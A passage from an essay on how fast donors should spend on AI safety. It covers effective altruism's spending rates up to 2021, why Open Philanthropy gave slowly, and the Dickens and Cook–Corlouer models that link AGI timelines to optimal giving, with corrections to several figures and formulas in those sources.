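Earlier in the interview, Wiblin had asked about people who expected AI to change society within a couple of decades, or even within the decade. Trammell agreed that donors should spend a lot immediately if the chance of this was high enough. He added, as Griffes had in 2016, that AI might make the world so rich that later philanthropists would have nothing to do.

He also saw ways AI might favour saving. It could raise investment returns, let each dollar do more good, or make it easier to protect property and hold institutions to their founders' aims. Higher returns are a weaker reason to save than they seem. For a single funder, they leave the best share to spend now unchanged when η is 1 and raise it when η is 2, because a donor who will be very rich later can afford to give more now. The chance that money will do more good after AGI, or last longer, is a better reason to wait,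 but not for a donor who wants to make the arrival of AGI safe.

Trammell called all this speculative and said that in principle it could go either way. On balance, though, he accepted that anyone who expected transformative AI within about ten years had "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". If it was further off, he thought it was unclear whether they should spend straight away or wait for a better opportunity.

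Trammell's advice to save depended on his guess that the present was not important enough to justify spending heavily. A donor who shared his economics but expected AGI within the decade could reach the opposite conclusion. Wiblin suggested that the dispute with these donors depended on technical questions about AI that none of the three people in the conversation was qualified to answer, and Trammell agreed.

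## How fast the money was spent up to 2021, and why it was slow

Trammell and Dickens tried to calculate how fast patient donors should give. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (July 2021), Benjamin Todd, who ran the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that the effective altruism movement's donors were giving just over 1% of their capital a year.

### What the figures count

Todd estimated the capital at $46.1 billion for every cause the movement supported, from malaria nets to AI safety. Good Ventures had $22.5 billion of it, which was 90% of Forbes's estimate of Moskovitz's wealth. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had another $16.5 billion, and its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he would donate most of his fortune. The other $7.1 billion was spread over many smaller donors, and $3.3 billion of that was the present value of gifts that GiveWell's donors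 would probably make in later years, which nobody could have spent in 2021.

His figure for yearly giving, $420 million, was an estimate he had made in early 2020 using Open Philanthropy's average grants for 2017 to 2019, so he was dividing the giving of about 2018 by the capital of 2021. The $420 million is 0.9% of $46.1 billion, slightly less than the "just over 1%" he reported.

In his 80,000 Hours talk that October, *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd warned that his figures could easily be off by a factor of five in either direction. If the total capital were wrong by that much, the spending rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.6%. The estimate for Good Ventures is much firmer, because most of Moskovitz's wealth was in companies whose shares had a market price. 80,000 Hours also gives a later figure for Open Philanthropy's grants, about $350 million in 2021. The table shows how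 much the rate changes depending on what is counted.

| Whose money | Yearly giving | Capital | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movement, 2015 | $160 million | $10 billion | 1.6% |
| Whole movement, Todd's 2021 estimate | $420 million | $46.1 billion | 0.9% |
| The same, leaving out FTX | $420 million | $29.6 billion | 1.4% |
| Good Ventures, with average grants for 2017 to 2019 | $252 million | $22.5 billion | 1.1% |
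| Good Ventures, with grants for 2021 | $350 million | $22.5 billion | 1.6% |

Every version is well under the 5% that GiveWell had set as a cap in 2015.

According to Todd, Open Philanthropy's grants rose from around $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million in 2017, then levelled off. Karnofsky gave a lower figure in 2018, telling a conference audience that Open Philanthropy had been giving a bit over $100 million a year for the previous couple of years. The two probably counted grants differently. Open Philanthropy sometimes committed three or five years of funding at once, and the series Todd used counts the whole sum in the first year.

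A single grant could therefore distort a year's total. Todd thought 2017 was unusually high because of grants to OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group in Washington. But CSET only opened in 2019, so he may have put that grant in the wrong year. The presentation slides *Effective Altruism* (2021) list the Open Philanthropy grants that looked likely to be for research, and those grants peaked in 2019.

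| Year | Likely research grants, all causes | Number of grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $22.4 million | 27 |
| 2017 | $57.7 million | 45 |
| 2018 | $38.6 million | 52 |
| 2019 | $122.5 million | 63 |
| 2020 | $77.7 million | 76 |
| 2021, first months only | $19.5 million | 14 |

The totals jump around, but the number of grants rises every full year.

These figures also cover all causes. In 2016, AI safety got only about $11 million out of more than $100 million. The spending rate for AI safety alone is hard to estimate for any year, because Good Ventures had no separate AI fund whose capital we could divide the AI grants by. We can only ask why the whole fortune was being spent so slowly, and then why AI safety did not get more of what was spent.

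### Fortunes that outgrew the grants

Spending was slow partly because the donors got richer. By Todd's estimates, giving grew by 21% a year from 2015 and capital by 37%. Annual giving rose to 2.6 times its 2015 level, but the share of capital spent each year fell by more than two-fifths. The $420 million would have been 4.2% of the capital the movement had in 2015.

If capital and grants both grow by 20% a year, the share of capital spent each year stays the same. The table starts from a share of 1.6%.

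| Yearly growth in capital | Yearly growth in grants | Spending rate after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 1.6% |
| 37% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 38% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 51% | 5.0% |

To get from 1.6% to 5% in five years, a donor in the last row has to give almost eight times as much in the fifth year as at the start.

Much of the growth in capital came suddenly, in 2020 and 2021. In July 2021 investors bought shares in FTX at a price that added $7.9 billion to Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth, equal to about 19 years of giving by the whole movement at $420 million a year. The spending rate fell that month, although no donor had decided to save more.

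The FTX founders also couldn't have spent most of this money. They owned most of the company, so trying to sell a large part of it would probably have crashed its price. They had not yet set up a foundation either, and were giving only a few million dollars a year. Todd warned that FTX could lose 80% of its value if the market crashed or a competitor overtook it, and in 2022 the company collapsed altogether.

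Illiquid wealth is a much weaker explanation for Good Ventures' slow giving. Facebook's shares trade every day, and selling enough to give away another 1% or 2% of a fortune each year is easier than selling the whole stake. Growth in capital alone doesn't explain the slow giving either. It would explain grants that rose every year but fell behind the capital, but Open Philanthropy deliberately stopped increasing its grants after 2017.

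### Too few grantmakers and too few people to fund

Karnofsky explained the plateau to MacAskill in the same 2018 interview. Open Philanthropy wanted to give more eventually, but first it wanted to strengthen its staff and get used to working at its current size, which was already large for a grantmaker. He expected this to take several years. Open Philanthropy had just hired a director of operations and was recruiting research analysts to help it choose between causes. Todd likewise says that Open Philanthropy held its grants level while it evaluated its progress and built up staff.

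A shortage of staff affects small grants most. In early 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, was asked why more AI safety projects weren't getting money. She said that judging an application from someone early in their career can take a lot of work, while the grant is often small, so grantmakers prefer to investigate things that could lead to larger grants. Open Philanthropy ran some scholarships for people early in their careers but preferred to leave most of these grants to others, such as Effective Altruism Funds, which pools money from individual donors. In 2018, though, Open Philanthropy's own staff were running some of those funds, so applicants for small grants may have been waiting for the same few people.

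Cotra thought her colleagues would like to see a senior researcher who could supervise several junior ones, such as a new professor who shared Open Philanthropy's priorities. A grant to such a person takes one investigation and produces several researchers, some of whom can later supervise others.

There were few people like this. In an 80,000 Hours interview around the same time, Cotra said that Open Philanthropy had come to prioritise causes with only about ten people working on them. Most of the effort went into persuading possible grantees that the problem was reasonable to work on. By 2018, Open Philanthropy had started a fellowship for promising young AI researchers, partly to show others in the field that safety was a good career move. Karnofsky had advertised for someone who wanted to think about AI strategy all day, and said that Open Philanthropy could fund a good enough candidate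 itself.

Open Philanthropy funded AI safety and biosecurity from the same fortune, so comparing the two helps explain why AI safety money was spent slowly. Todd points out that biosecurity already had a community of conventional researchers whom donors could pay, while AI safety had none, and he thought this was why AI safety money took longer to deploy. His explanation fits what happened in 2016, when AI got more senior staff time than any other focus area but only about half as much money as biosecurity. Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have spent so much senior staff time, its scarcest resource, on AI if it had simply thought AI could wait.

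Todd estimated the mismatch between money and people using figures he called "semi-made-up". In 2015 the movement had $10 billion and about 2,500 people. Paying 30% of them $100,000 each would cost $75 million a year, and the $10 billion could provide $200 million a year indefinitely if donors withdrew 2% a year. By 2021 the cost of employing 30% had risen to $225 million a year and the available income to $1 billion, so the annual surplus had grown from $125 million to $775 million. He also thought Moskovitz and Tuna would soon have to give about $1 billion a year to give everything away in their lifetimes. That would pay 10,000 people $100,000 each, but Todd counted only 7,400 active members in the movement.

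This exaggerates the problem, since donors can pay people outside the movement, buy computing power or fund whole university departments. There were also more applicants than posts for junior and supporting jobs. Todd counted about 40 of these jobs advertised in two months, or perhaps 240 a year, and guessed that around 1,000 people in the movement were early in their careers and looking for one. The shortage was of people who could start and run the organisations that would employ them, and of grantmakers who could judge those organisations. Todd said he would usually prefer one extra person who was good at this work to $3 million a year in donations, and often to $10 million.

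Todd's valuation deserves a little less weight because his charity existed to steer people into such careers and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. But Open Philanthropy's behaviour is consistent with his view. The steady rise in the number of its research grants also fits a slowly growing staff.

A lack of grantmakers can explain why AI safety got so little, but not why Good Ventures didn't give more overall. It could have given much more to GiveWell's top charities at any time, with hardly any extra work by Open Philanthropy. It kept the money because it wanted to use it for something else later. Karnofsky said in 2018 that Good Ventures did not have enough money to fund those charities to their full capacity, given everything else it wanted to do.

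Capacity was also partly a choice. Karnofsky described hiring as the decision he was most nervous about, because a bad hire is a huge problem and he often had to decide within a week. He could have hired faster and accepted more mistakes. Whether that would have been wise depends on how much harm the delay did, which in turn depends on how soon he thought the money would be needed.

### Waiting for better answers

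The 2016 argument for saving was that Good Ventures might later find much better uses for billions of dollars than it had at the time. By 2018 Open Philanthropy was trying to find out whether this was true, and Karnofsky described two questions that could each redirect the whole budget. One was how much a chicken's experience matters. If it matters 1% as much as a human's, all the money should go to farm animals, but if it matters only 0.001% as much, all of it should go to people. The other was how many people will live in the future, because if the number is large enough, preventing extinction is more important than anything else.

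His staff were filling in a table of how many people and animals each possible grant would help, and how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. They had also looked for a "last dollar" for long-term causes, meaning something that could absorb almost unlimited money, as cash transfers can for global poverty. Their best candidate was research to speed up vaccine and treatment development in a pandemic. They thought they could spend over $10 billion on it, at a cost of about $245 trillion for each extinction prevented.

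That figure is so high because it is the price of preventing extinction with certainty, while a grant would change the odds only slightly. At this price, $10 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.004 percentage points. The full figure, divided among everyone alive in 2018, is about $32,000 per life. Karnofsky thought the cost per death averted was roughly comparable with that of GiveWell's top charities, presumably because the research would also save people in smaller pandemics. He stressed that the number was just a guess.

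The estimate sets a low bar for an AI safety grant. A $1 million grant would do more good per dollar than Open Philanthropy's last dollar if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 245 million. Someone who believed that AI was a serious threat and that research could reduce it would expect many ordinary grants to pass. Karnofsky expected most of Open Philanthropy's long-term spending to do better than this. So if the estimate was anywhere near right, Open Philanthropy spent slowly on AI because it had trouble finding grants it was confident would help at all, not because it expected saved money to do more good.

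A better explanation for the total is that Open Philanthropy did not want to expand a cause before it knew how much that cause should eventually get. Working this out took much longer than it had planned. At the end of 2016, Karnofsky planned to hold grants level for 2017 while his views on how to divide the money became clearer. He gave much the same reason in 2018, and in early 2021 Cotra was still working on how much the last dollar for long-term causes would achieve.

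Research in a fast-moving field can also go out of date before it is finished. Cotra began investigating when transformative AI would arrive in 2019 and released a draft in September 2020. She wrote it to persuade sceptical academics that it might arrive sooner than they thought. While she was writing, OpenAI published the language model GPT-3, and some of the academics she meant to persuade began telling her that her dates were too late.

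### Other causes and other donors

Cotra described how Open Philanthropy divided Good Ventures' money between three outlooks: helping people alive today, helping animals alive today, and protecting the long-term future. AI safety shared the last portion with biosecurity and other work. This limited what AI safety could ever receive and is a good reason not to compare AI grants with the whole $22.5 billion.

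Competition between causes does not explain why the total was low, because most of the money that AI safety did not get went unspent. The competition mattered more indirectly, by giving Open Philanthropy a hard question to answer before it expanded any of its giving.

Open Philanthropy also limited many of its grants according to how much other donors gave. In 2018 Karnofsky said it was very hesitant to provide more than half of any organisation's budget, unless it knew the organisation well enough to be the only funder holding it to account. It would not go above half for most groups working on existential risk or building up effective altruism. A group under this limit that raised $2 million elsewhere could get at most $2 million from Open Philanthropy, even if it could have used $10 million.

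In 2018 he said he did not want groups to depend so heavily on one funder. Karnofsky had given another reason in 2016: if Open Philanthropy always filled the gap, other donors would learn to avoid the causes it cared about, and those causes might end up with less money overall. Because of the policy, an AI safety organisation could be short of funds while the largest donor in the field had billions, and a small donor's gift to it could be worth twice its face value.

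It makes little difference to the spending rate, however. Paying for the whole field in 2016 would have taken less than 0.1% of a $10 billion fortune, by AI Impacts' estimate. The limit could have mattered on that scale only if more money would have made the field grow much faster, and the shortage of people to run things would have constrained that growth.

### What AI timelines can explain

The donors' public statements give only limited support to the idea that they gave slowly because they thought AI was decades away. In 2018 Karnofsky explained the level of spending by the need for staff, operations and clearer priorities, and did not say that AI could wait. When MacAskill asked him which causes excited him, Karnofsky said he had become more enthusiastic about long-term work because people might be living at a uniquely important moment, and named highly capable AI as one of the reasons.

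The order of events also suggests that timelines were not the original reason for saving. GiveWell set its 5% cap, which applied to every cause, six months before Karnofsky published his estimate for transformative AI. The commenter who doubted in 2021 that timelines affected Open Philanthropy's saving at all was an outsider, but was probably right about how it made the decision.

Dickens replied to the comment about his post that donors focused on the long-term future were more likely than not spending too slowly. He expected them to speed up a lot anyway, as the field's capacity grew and more of the capital became liquid. Citing Todd, he said about half the capital was too illiquid to spend at the time.

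Many of the movement's leaders seem to have wanted donors to give faster. At a meeting in 2020, their median answer was that donors should aim to give 3% of their capital a year, and Todd reports that even people fairly sympathetic to patient philanthropy wanted more than 1%. On a total of $46.1 billion, 3% would have been about $1.4 billion. This suggests that an obstacle was keeping spending down, since people who prefer to save do not usually set a target three times the current rate. But in early 2020 Todd had believed that donors to long-term causes were already giving about 3%, so some of the leaders may have thought the current rate was fine, and the gap may have opened when the fortunes grew.

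Timelines did affect Open Philanthropy's plans for dividing the money. Cotra said that around the start of 2019 it hoped to expand towards its peak level of giving and wanted to know which causes should get most of the increase. She said the most urgent factual question was basically when transformative AI might arrive. In the 2021 discussion, she added that a median date of 2032 instead of 2050 would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. Her colleagues were running projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines than hers. So Open Philanthropy would probably have spent more on AI if it had expected AGI sooner, even though nobody there was calculating a savings rate from a forecast.

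Long timelines also made the other reasons for delay easier to accept. Suppose Open Philanthropy pauses its growth for three years to hire and think. If it believes transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, with the same chance each year, then the chance of it arriving during the pause is about 1.6%. For a funder who believes there is a 50% chance within ten years, the chance of it arriving during the same pause is about 19%. The first funder can sensibly get its operations in order before expanding, while the second would have to consider hiring faster than it liked, funding more than half of an organisation's budget and accepting more bad grants.

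Cotra, at Open Philanthropy, forecast a 12% to 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of 2055. If its arrival makes safety money useless, these figures are equivalent to yearly risks of about 1% and 2% respectively. By Trammell's rule of thumb, a patient donor with no other reason to discount would then give 1% to 2% a year. Good Ventures was giving between 1.1% and 1.6%, depending on how one counts. No one's stated reasons explain the match, and the rule assumes a donor who never means to run out of money, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna meant to spend everything. Still, a low rate was roughly what the forecast implied anyway, so the rate alone cannot show whether the forecast was responsible.

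Beliefs about AI timelines changed little in these years, so nobody could tell whether shorter timelines would have made donors spend faster. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and Cotra later put it at 12% to 15%. Open Philanthropy's grants rose from an average of around $250 million in 2017 to 2019 to about $350 million in 2021. By then Moskovitz was much richer, Open Philanthropy had more researchers, Cotra had finished her draft and GPT-3 had changed some people's minds about AI. Any of these could have produced the increase, which covered all cause areas.

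The record is fairly clear that Good Ventures' ability to sell shares was not the main obstacle to faster spending, and that the 2017 plateau was a decision. It also shows that AI safety had a real shortage of people to fund, beyond any general preference for saving. It cannot show how quickly Open Philanthropy would have overcome that shortage if it had expected AGI within ten years. Answering that would require a period when forecasters came to expect AGI much sooner while the supply of grantmakers and researchers stayed about the same.

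## Models that put a date on AGI, 2021 to 2022

In 2021 and 2022, three researchers built two models for AI safety donors. With a model, one can change the forecast for AGI and hold everything else fixed, which isn't possible with the record up to 2021.

### From a forecast to a discount rate

A simple calculation, which comes from neither model, illustrates the basic effect. Suppose money is useless once AGI exists, and AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. A 10% chance within 20 years then means a yearly chance of about 0.5%, since 0.995²⁰ is about 0.90. A 50% chance within ten years means a yearly chance of about 7%. The donor adds the yearly chance to the discount rate, as with any other risk of losing the money.

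The table uses the results in Trammell's formula for a single patient funder, assuming a 5% return and other risks of 0.5% a year. As before, η measures how fast returns diminish.

| Forecast | Added to the discount rate | Best share to give each year if η is 1 | Best share if η is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of AGI within 20 years | 0.5 points | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% chance within 30 years | 2.3 points | 2.8% | 3.9% |
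| 50% chance within 20 years | 3.4 points | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| 50% chance within 10 years | 6.7 points | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| 50% chance within 5 years | 12.9 points | 13.4% | 9.2% |

The first forecast is close to Karnofsky's in 2016. A donor who moves from it to even odds of AGI within ten years should give about seven times as fast if η is 1, but twice as fast if η is 2.

The same reasoning applies to donors who care mainly about people alive today. The forum post *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* describes a case in which AGI is known to be a year away and slow projects achieve nothing after it arrives. In that case, donors should give all their money to fast projects. If AGI next year is only a possibility, they should shift some of their money towards fast projects, and shift more if the chance is 50% than if it is 10%.

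This formula is too simple for AI safety. It assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, which few forecasters believe. It also assumes that each year's grants have their effect in that year, as cash transfers do. Safety research has its effect when AGI arrives, so work from 2022 may still be useful in 2040 if it isn't out of date. A better model has to include how much research will have accumulated by each possible arrival date.

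### Dickens's model

In *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (2020), Michael Dickens, who had estimated the philanthropic discount rate, compared several simple models of when to give to reduce extinction risk. None included a date for AGI, and on the whole they did not strongly favour either giving now or saving. The simplest model favoured saving, while a fast-growing movement or more spending by outsiders favoured giving now. To solve the models, he had to limit the donor to two dates for giving, now or a century later.

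In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) replaced the continuing risk with a single event, the arrival of AGI. Dickens treats everyone who funds AI safety as one donor. At the start of each decade for two centuries, the donor decides what share of the capital to spend on safety research and invests the rest. When AGI arrives, everyone dies unless enough research has been done, and nobody knows in advance how much is enough. If the AGI is safe, the donor can spend any remaining money on other good causes.

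Each decade's score is the product of three numbers: the chance that AGI arrives in that decade, the chance that the research done by then is enough, and the logarithm of the money left. A plan's score is the sum of its scores for all decades.

Both unknowns, the date of AGI and the amount of research needed, follow a lognormal distribution, so the true value is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The distribution has a long tail, so the longer the donor has waited for AGI, the longer they should expect to keep waiting.

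With a median AGI date of 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year within a few decades of that date, then slows if AGI still hasn't come. If the median is 100 years away, the donor should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that.

Dickens appears to get these yearly rates by dividing each decade's share by ten, so 5% a year probably means spending half the capital at the start of the first decade. A donor who gave a fixed share of the remaining capital every year would have to give 6.7% a year to spend half in ten years.

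### Why leftover money holds the rate down

These rates are low mainly because the donor wants money left after AGI. Suppose a fund has $1 billion, AGI is about to arrive, and it has a 50% chance of being safe if the donor spends nothing more. Spending part of the fund raises that chance but lowers the value of surviving, because less money remains. The table shows how high the chance of safety must rise to make the spending worthwhile.

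| Share of the fund spent | Chance of safety needed, counting money in millions of dollars | Chance needed, counting money in single dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| 50% | 55.6% | 51.7% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| 99% | Never worthwhile | 64.3% |

A donor who cared only about safety would spend 99% of the fund for any improvement in safety, however small. The two columns differ because extinction scores zero, and so does surviving with one unit of money, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. If the unit is a million dollars, a safe future in which the donor has $1 million left counts as no better than extinction. How bad extinction is therefore depends on the choice of unit, which should not matter.

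An earlier draft gave no value to leftover money and only minimised the chance of extinction. It also favoured faster spending when timelines were shorter, but its spending rates were much higher than the later version's. With short timelines and low investment returns, the best plan was to spend a little each decade and then everything at once, usually in or just before the decade when AGI was most likely. Dickens thought this version made the question trivial, because a donor who can buy only safety research will obviously buy a lot of it.

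In the comments on the essay, William Kiely argued that the earlier draft was more reasonable. He reasoned that if a safe AGI can deal with later risks to humanity, the future will be enormously valuable whether or not donors have money left, so they should simply make a safe AGI as likely as possible. He also found it odd that the money could go only to AI safety before AGI but to anything afterwards, and suggested setting aside a separate sum for each cause and working out the best spending rate for each one. Dickens answered that he had no well-formed view of what the world would be like after AGI. He had mainly wanted to know whether timelines affect the spending rate at all, and he considered the result stronger because it held even under an assumption that favoured saving.

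That is a good reason to trust the direction of the result, but it makes 3% and 5% poor targets for a donor who agrees with Kiely. The assumption fits Good Ventures somewhat better, since it did want money for other causes, though it could also have spent that money before AGI.

Another reader asked about people instead of money, since safety researchers seemed scarcer than funding. Dickens reran the model with recruiting and training in place of investment. He assumed the field had 1% of the labour it would probably need, that recruiting and training made it grow by 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to do no direct research until 2050 and then put about 30% of each decade's labour into it. This plan accepts a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the research starts. In the model, early research would probably have been too little anyway, because a field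 with 1% of the labour it needs takes 25 years to reach 100% at that growth rate. Dickens was not sure he had modelled labour correctly, and this version ignores the possibility that early research helps to recruit people.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

The larger model came out in October 2022 in Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. It also has a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety, but this funder can change the spending rate at any time and cares only about whether AGI goes well.

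The funder buys two things. One is research, which includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. The other is influence over the people who develop AGI, through personal connections or through policy. If x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence, both in millions of dollars, their best guesses give

yearly change in money = r × money − x − y

yearly change in research = x^0.3 − 0.03 × research

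yearly change in influence = c × y^0.2 × influence^0.3 − 0.25 × influence

The growth rate r starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents on x and y set the diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research that year, and doubling the influence budget produces 1.15 times as much new influence. The research exponent of 0.3 corresponds to an η of 0.7 in Trammell's terms. Spending ten years' research budget in one year would produce about twice as much research as an ordinary year, or a fifth of what the same money would produce if spread evenly over ten years. The funder therefore has a strong reason to spend something in the early years.

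Research loses about 3% of its value each year as the field moves on. Influence loses about a quarter each year, so half of it is gone in less than three years. (The published equation has the wrong sign for the loss of influence, so with the value they give, influence would grow by itself.) Existing influence makes more influence easier to get, but competition, measured by c, raises the price. They guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy only 2% as much.

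Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness:

preparedness = (w × research^0.3 + (1 − w) × influence^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Here w is the weight on research. For a given total, preparedness is higher when research and influence are balanced. With equal weights, 50 units each of research and influence give a preparedness of 50, while 100 units of research and no influence give only about 10. Cook and Corlouer chose this formula because they regarded safety as mainly a technical problem, but one that researchers could not solve in practice without influencing AI developers.

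The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, S:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

Their technical description omits the "1 ÷". Without it, the result is always greater than 1 and so cannot be a probability. A simplified version of the model in the same work uses the correct formula.

S₀ is the preparedness at which success is as likely as failure, and l sets the steepness of the curve. Users choose l and the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. The first three columns of the table give the values for the three cases Cook and Corlouer studied, and the rest follows from the formula. The units of preparedness are arbitrary, so only comparisons between rows and columns are meaningful.

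| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI arrived in 2022 | l | Extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance | Gain from one more unit in 2022 | Gain from one more unit at S₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 | 3.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |

The funder then maximises

∫ chance of success(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

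where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The last factor is a 2% discount rate for other catastrophes and anything else that could make the work useless, so success in 2100 counts about 21% as much as success in 2022. Money left over counts for nothing.

The equations have no neat solution. Cook and Corlouer solved them numerically and warned that their program does not always find the best plan.

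### The recommended rates

The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The middle column is for 2040, the median AGI forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, in October 2022.

| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

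Cook and Corlouer give three different figures for the bottom right cell, the hard case with a 2050 median: 6.5%, about 5%, and 9%. The 9% is probably a slip. The same sentence gives 6% for the hard case with a 2040 median, and swapping the two would bring them close to the figures elsewhere. It would also fit the statement that the hard case with a 2050 median has the lowest rate.

They roughly estimated that donors were spending 3% at most, which is below even that rate. For Open Philanthropy, they assumed that at least a sixth of $17.8 billion was meant for AI, and compared that with AI grants of $80 million in 2021.

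If the problem is harder, the funder should spend faster when the median AGI date is 2030, but more slowly when it is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. In the hard case, an extra unit of preparedness does more than six times as much good in the middle of the curve as at the start. A funder with decades left can let the money grow before spending to reach the middle, but one with eight years has to start spending at once.

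The next table shows how much a donor loses by spending a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence, instead of following the best plan. A high recommended rate does not show this by itself. Figures are rounded to the nearest whole percent.

| Difficulty | Gain, median date 2030 | Gain, median date 2040 | Gain, median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Medium | 39% | 15% | 12% |
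| Hard | 12% | 6% | 2% |

These gains are relative, so a gain of 15% raises a 28% chance of success to about 32%. Elsewhere, Cook and Corlouer describe the gain for medium difficulty and medium timelines as around 30%, twice the figure in their table. They consider the table a lower bound, but it is the only full set of results.

They also calculated how success depends on the size of the fund. Having 10% more money raises the score by 4.7%, and having 50% more raises it by 21.8%. So in the middle case, better timing is worth about as much as a third more money. In the hard case with a 2050 median, better timing is worth almost nothing. A donor who held both beliefs could have given 4% a year and been nearly right. Giving 1% a year would have lowered the score more, but the table doesn't show by how much.

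All these results were calculated as if each input were known. In an addendum of November 2022, Cook gave nearly every input a range and looked for the spending rates that did best across the ranges. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. When the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. Cook called these results preliminary because they used few samples, but they are still a better guide than the main table for a donor who doesn't know which cell to believe. They support a much smaller increase in spending than the headline range of 5% to 35% does.

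### What changes the answer

Donors should spend faster if the discount rate is higher, as in Trammell's formula, and more slowly if their capital grows more slowly. Even when Cook and Corlouer cut growth to 5%, the best spending rate was still higher than the rate at which donors were giving. At lower growth rates, the funder should give faster than the money grows, whereas at 20% growth, the capital of a funder who gives 12% a year still increases.

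The 20% is one of the weakest inputs. Cook and Corlouer derived it from the growth of the effective altruism movement's capital, which they put at $10 billion in 2015 and $32.3 billion in mid-2022. They calculated 21% a year, but that growth over seven years is about 18% a year. More than half of the later total was Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, which was a new donor's fortune rather than a return on the movement's existing money, and it vanished within weeks of publication. Without it, the same calculation gives about 6% a year.

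His collapse also affected the starting sum, which Cook and Corlouer had assumed was at least $4 billion for AI safety. In their model, halving the money lowers the score by 31%, and a poorer funder should also spend a smaller share of its money. A funder with a tenth of the money does better to save until it can afford to move up the steep part of the curve.

AGI timelines alone don't determine the spending rate either. Forethought argues that a donor should weigh each scenario by its probability and by how much good the money can do in it. Cook and Corlouer found a case with a median AGI date of 2030 in which the funder should still save. The chance of success there is only 0.1% at the start, the discount rate is low, and research can largely replace influence, so the funder gives up on the early scenarios and prepares for the late ones. In another case, with a 2050 median, they found that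 the funder should spend heavily at once because research is a poor substitute for influence and influence will soon become expensive.

To their surprise, they found that the funder should spend faster if research gets cheaper as it accumulates, but also if it gets more expensive. The first case is easy to understand, and they left explaining the second for later work.

### The fire alarm

Donors who saved often hoped to see AGI coming and spend heavily just before it arrived. Cook and Corlouer call such a warning a fire alarm. In their model, a funder who gets this warning learns exactly how long is left and can then spend a fixed fraction of the remaining money. Their main results do not include the fire alarm.

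They guessed that the warning would last six months, with a range from one month to two years. They based this on how far a less careful company would be behind a leading one that had built AGI but was holding it back for safety. They also guessed that the funder could spend only 10% of the money in that time, because the alarm might be false, the assets might be hard to sell and transfers take time.

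Cook and Corlouer expected late money to buy much less than early money. Useful research might be possible only inside secure laboratories, developers might distrust outsiders, and people might care less about pay if they thought AGI was months away. In favor of late spending, everyone would know what AGI looked like, and funders could carry out plans they had prepared. Cook and Corlouer lowered the exponent on research spending during the alarm from 0.3 to 0.05, and the exponent on influence spending from 0.2 to 0.1.

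Even so, an alarm that let the funder spend 10% of the money over six months raised the score by 36%, and one that allowed 20% over a year raised it by 56%. The alarm also raised the best spending rate before it went off, although the chance to spend late might be expected to favour saving. They speculated that the alarm acts like extra money, and a richer funder spends a larger share.

Trammell found an error in this part of the model. The value of spending during the alarm, compared with spending before it, depends on the unit of money. Suppose the funder spends $400 million a year on research during the alarm. If money is counted in millions, this buys about 22% as much new research as it would have before the alarm, because 400^0.05 is about 22% of 400^0.3. If it is counted in single dollars, the same sum buys less than 1% as much. If it is counted in billions, the sum is 0.4 and buys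 26% more, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a smaller power gives a larger result.

Cook replied that the main results assume no spending during an alarm. The fund was also worth thousands of millions, so the smaller exponent at least worked in the intended direction. In a future version he planned to keep the same exponent and multiply the result by a constant, which would remove the problem. The problem therefore does not affect the two main tables. It probably does not affect the addendum either, because the exponents there are the same before and during the alarm. But the gains of 36% and 56% still depend on measuring money in millions. Cook later called this part of the model "subtly problematic" and had not recalculated the results. He also suggested that if AI automates science shortly before AGI, money spent on research in that period might do more good than money spent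 earlier. He guessed that capital would most likely be useless after AGI, which favours giving more aggressively.

### Why the two models disagree

In both models, donors should give faster if AGI is closer, but the recommended rates differ greatly. The table also includes the simple conversion from the start of the section, with η = 1.

| Time until a 50% chance of AGI | Simple conversion | Dickens | Cook and Corlouer |
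|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 years | 7.2% | 5% | 25% to 35% |
| About 20 years | 3.9% | not given | 8% to 18% |
| About 30 years | 2.8% | 3% at its peak | 5% to 15% |
| 100 years | 1.2% | 0% for 50 years, then about 1% | not given |

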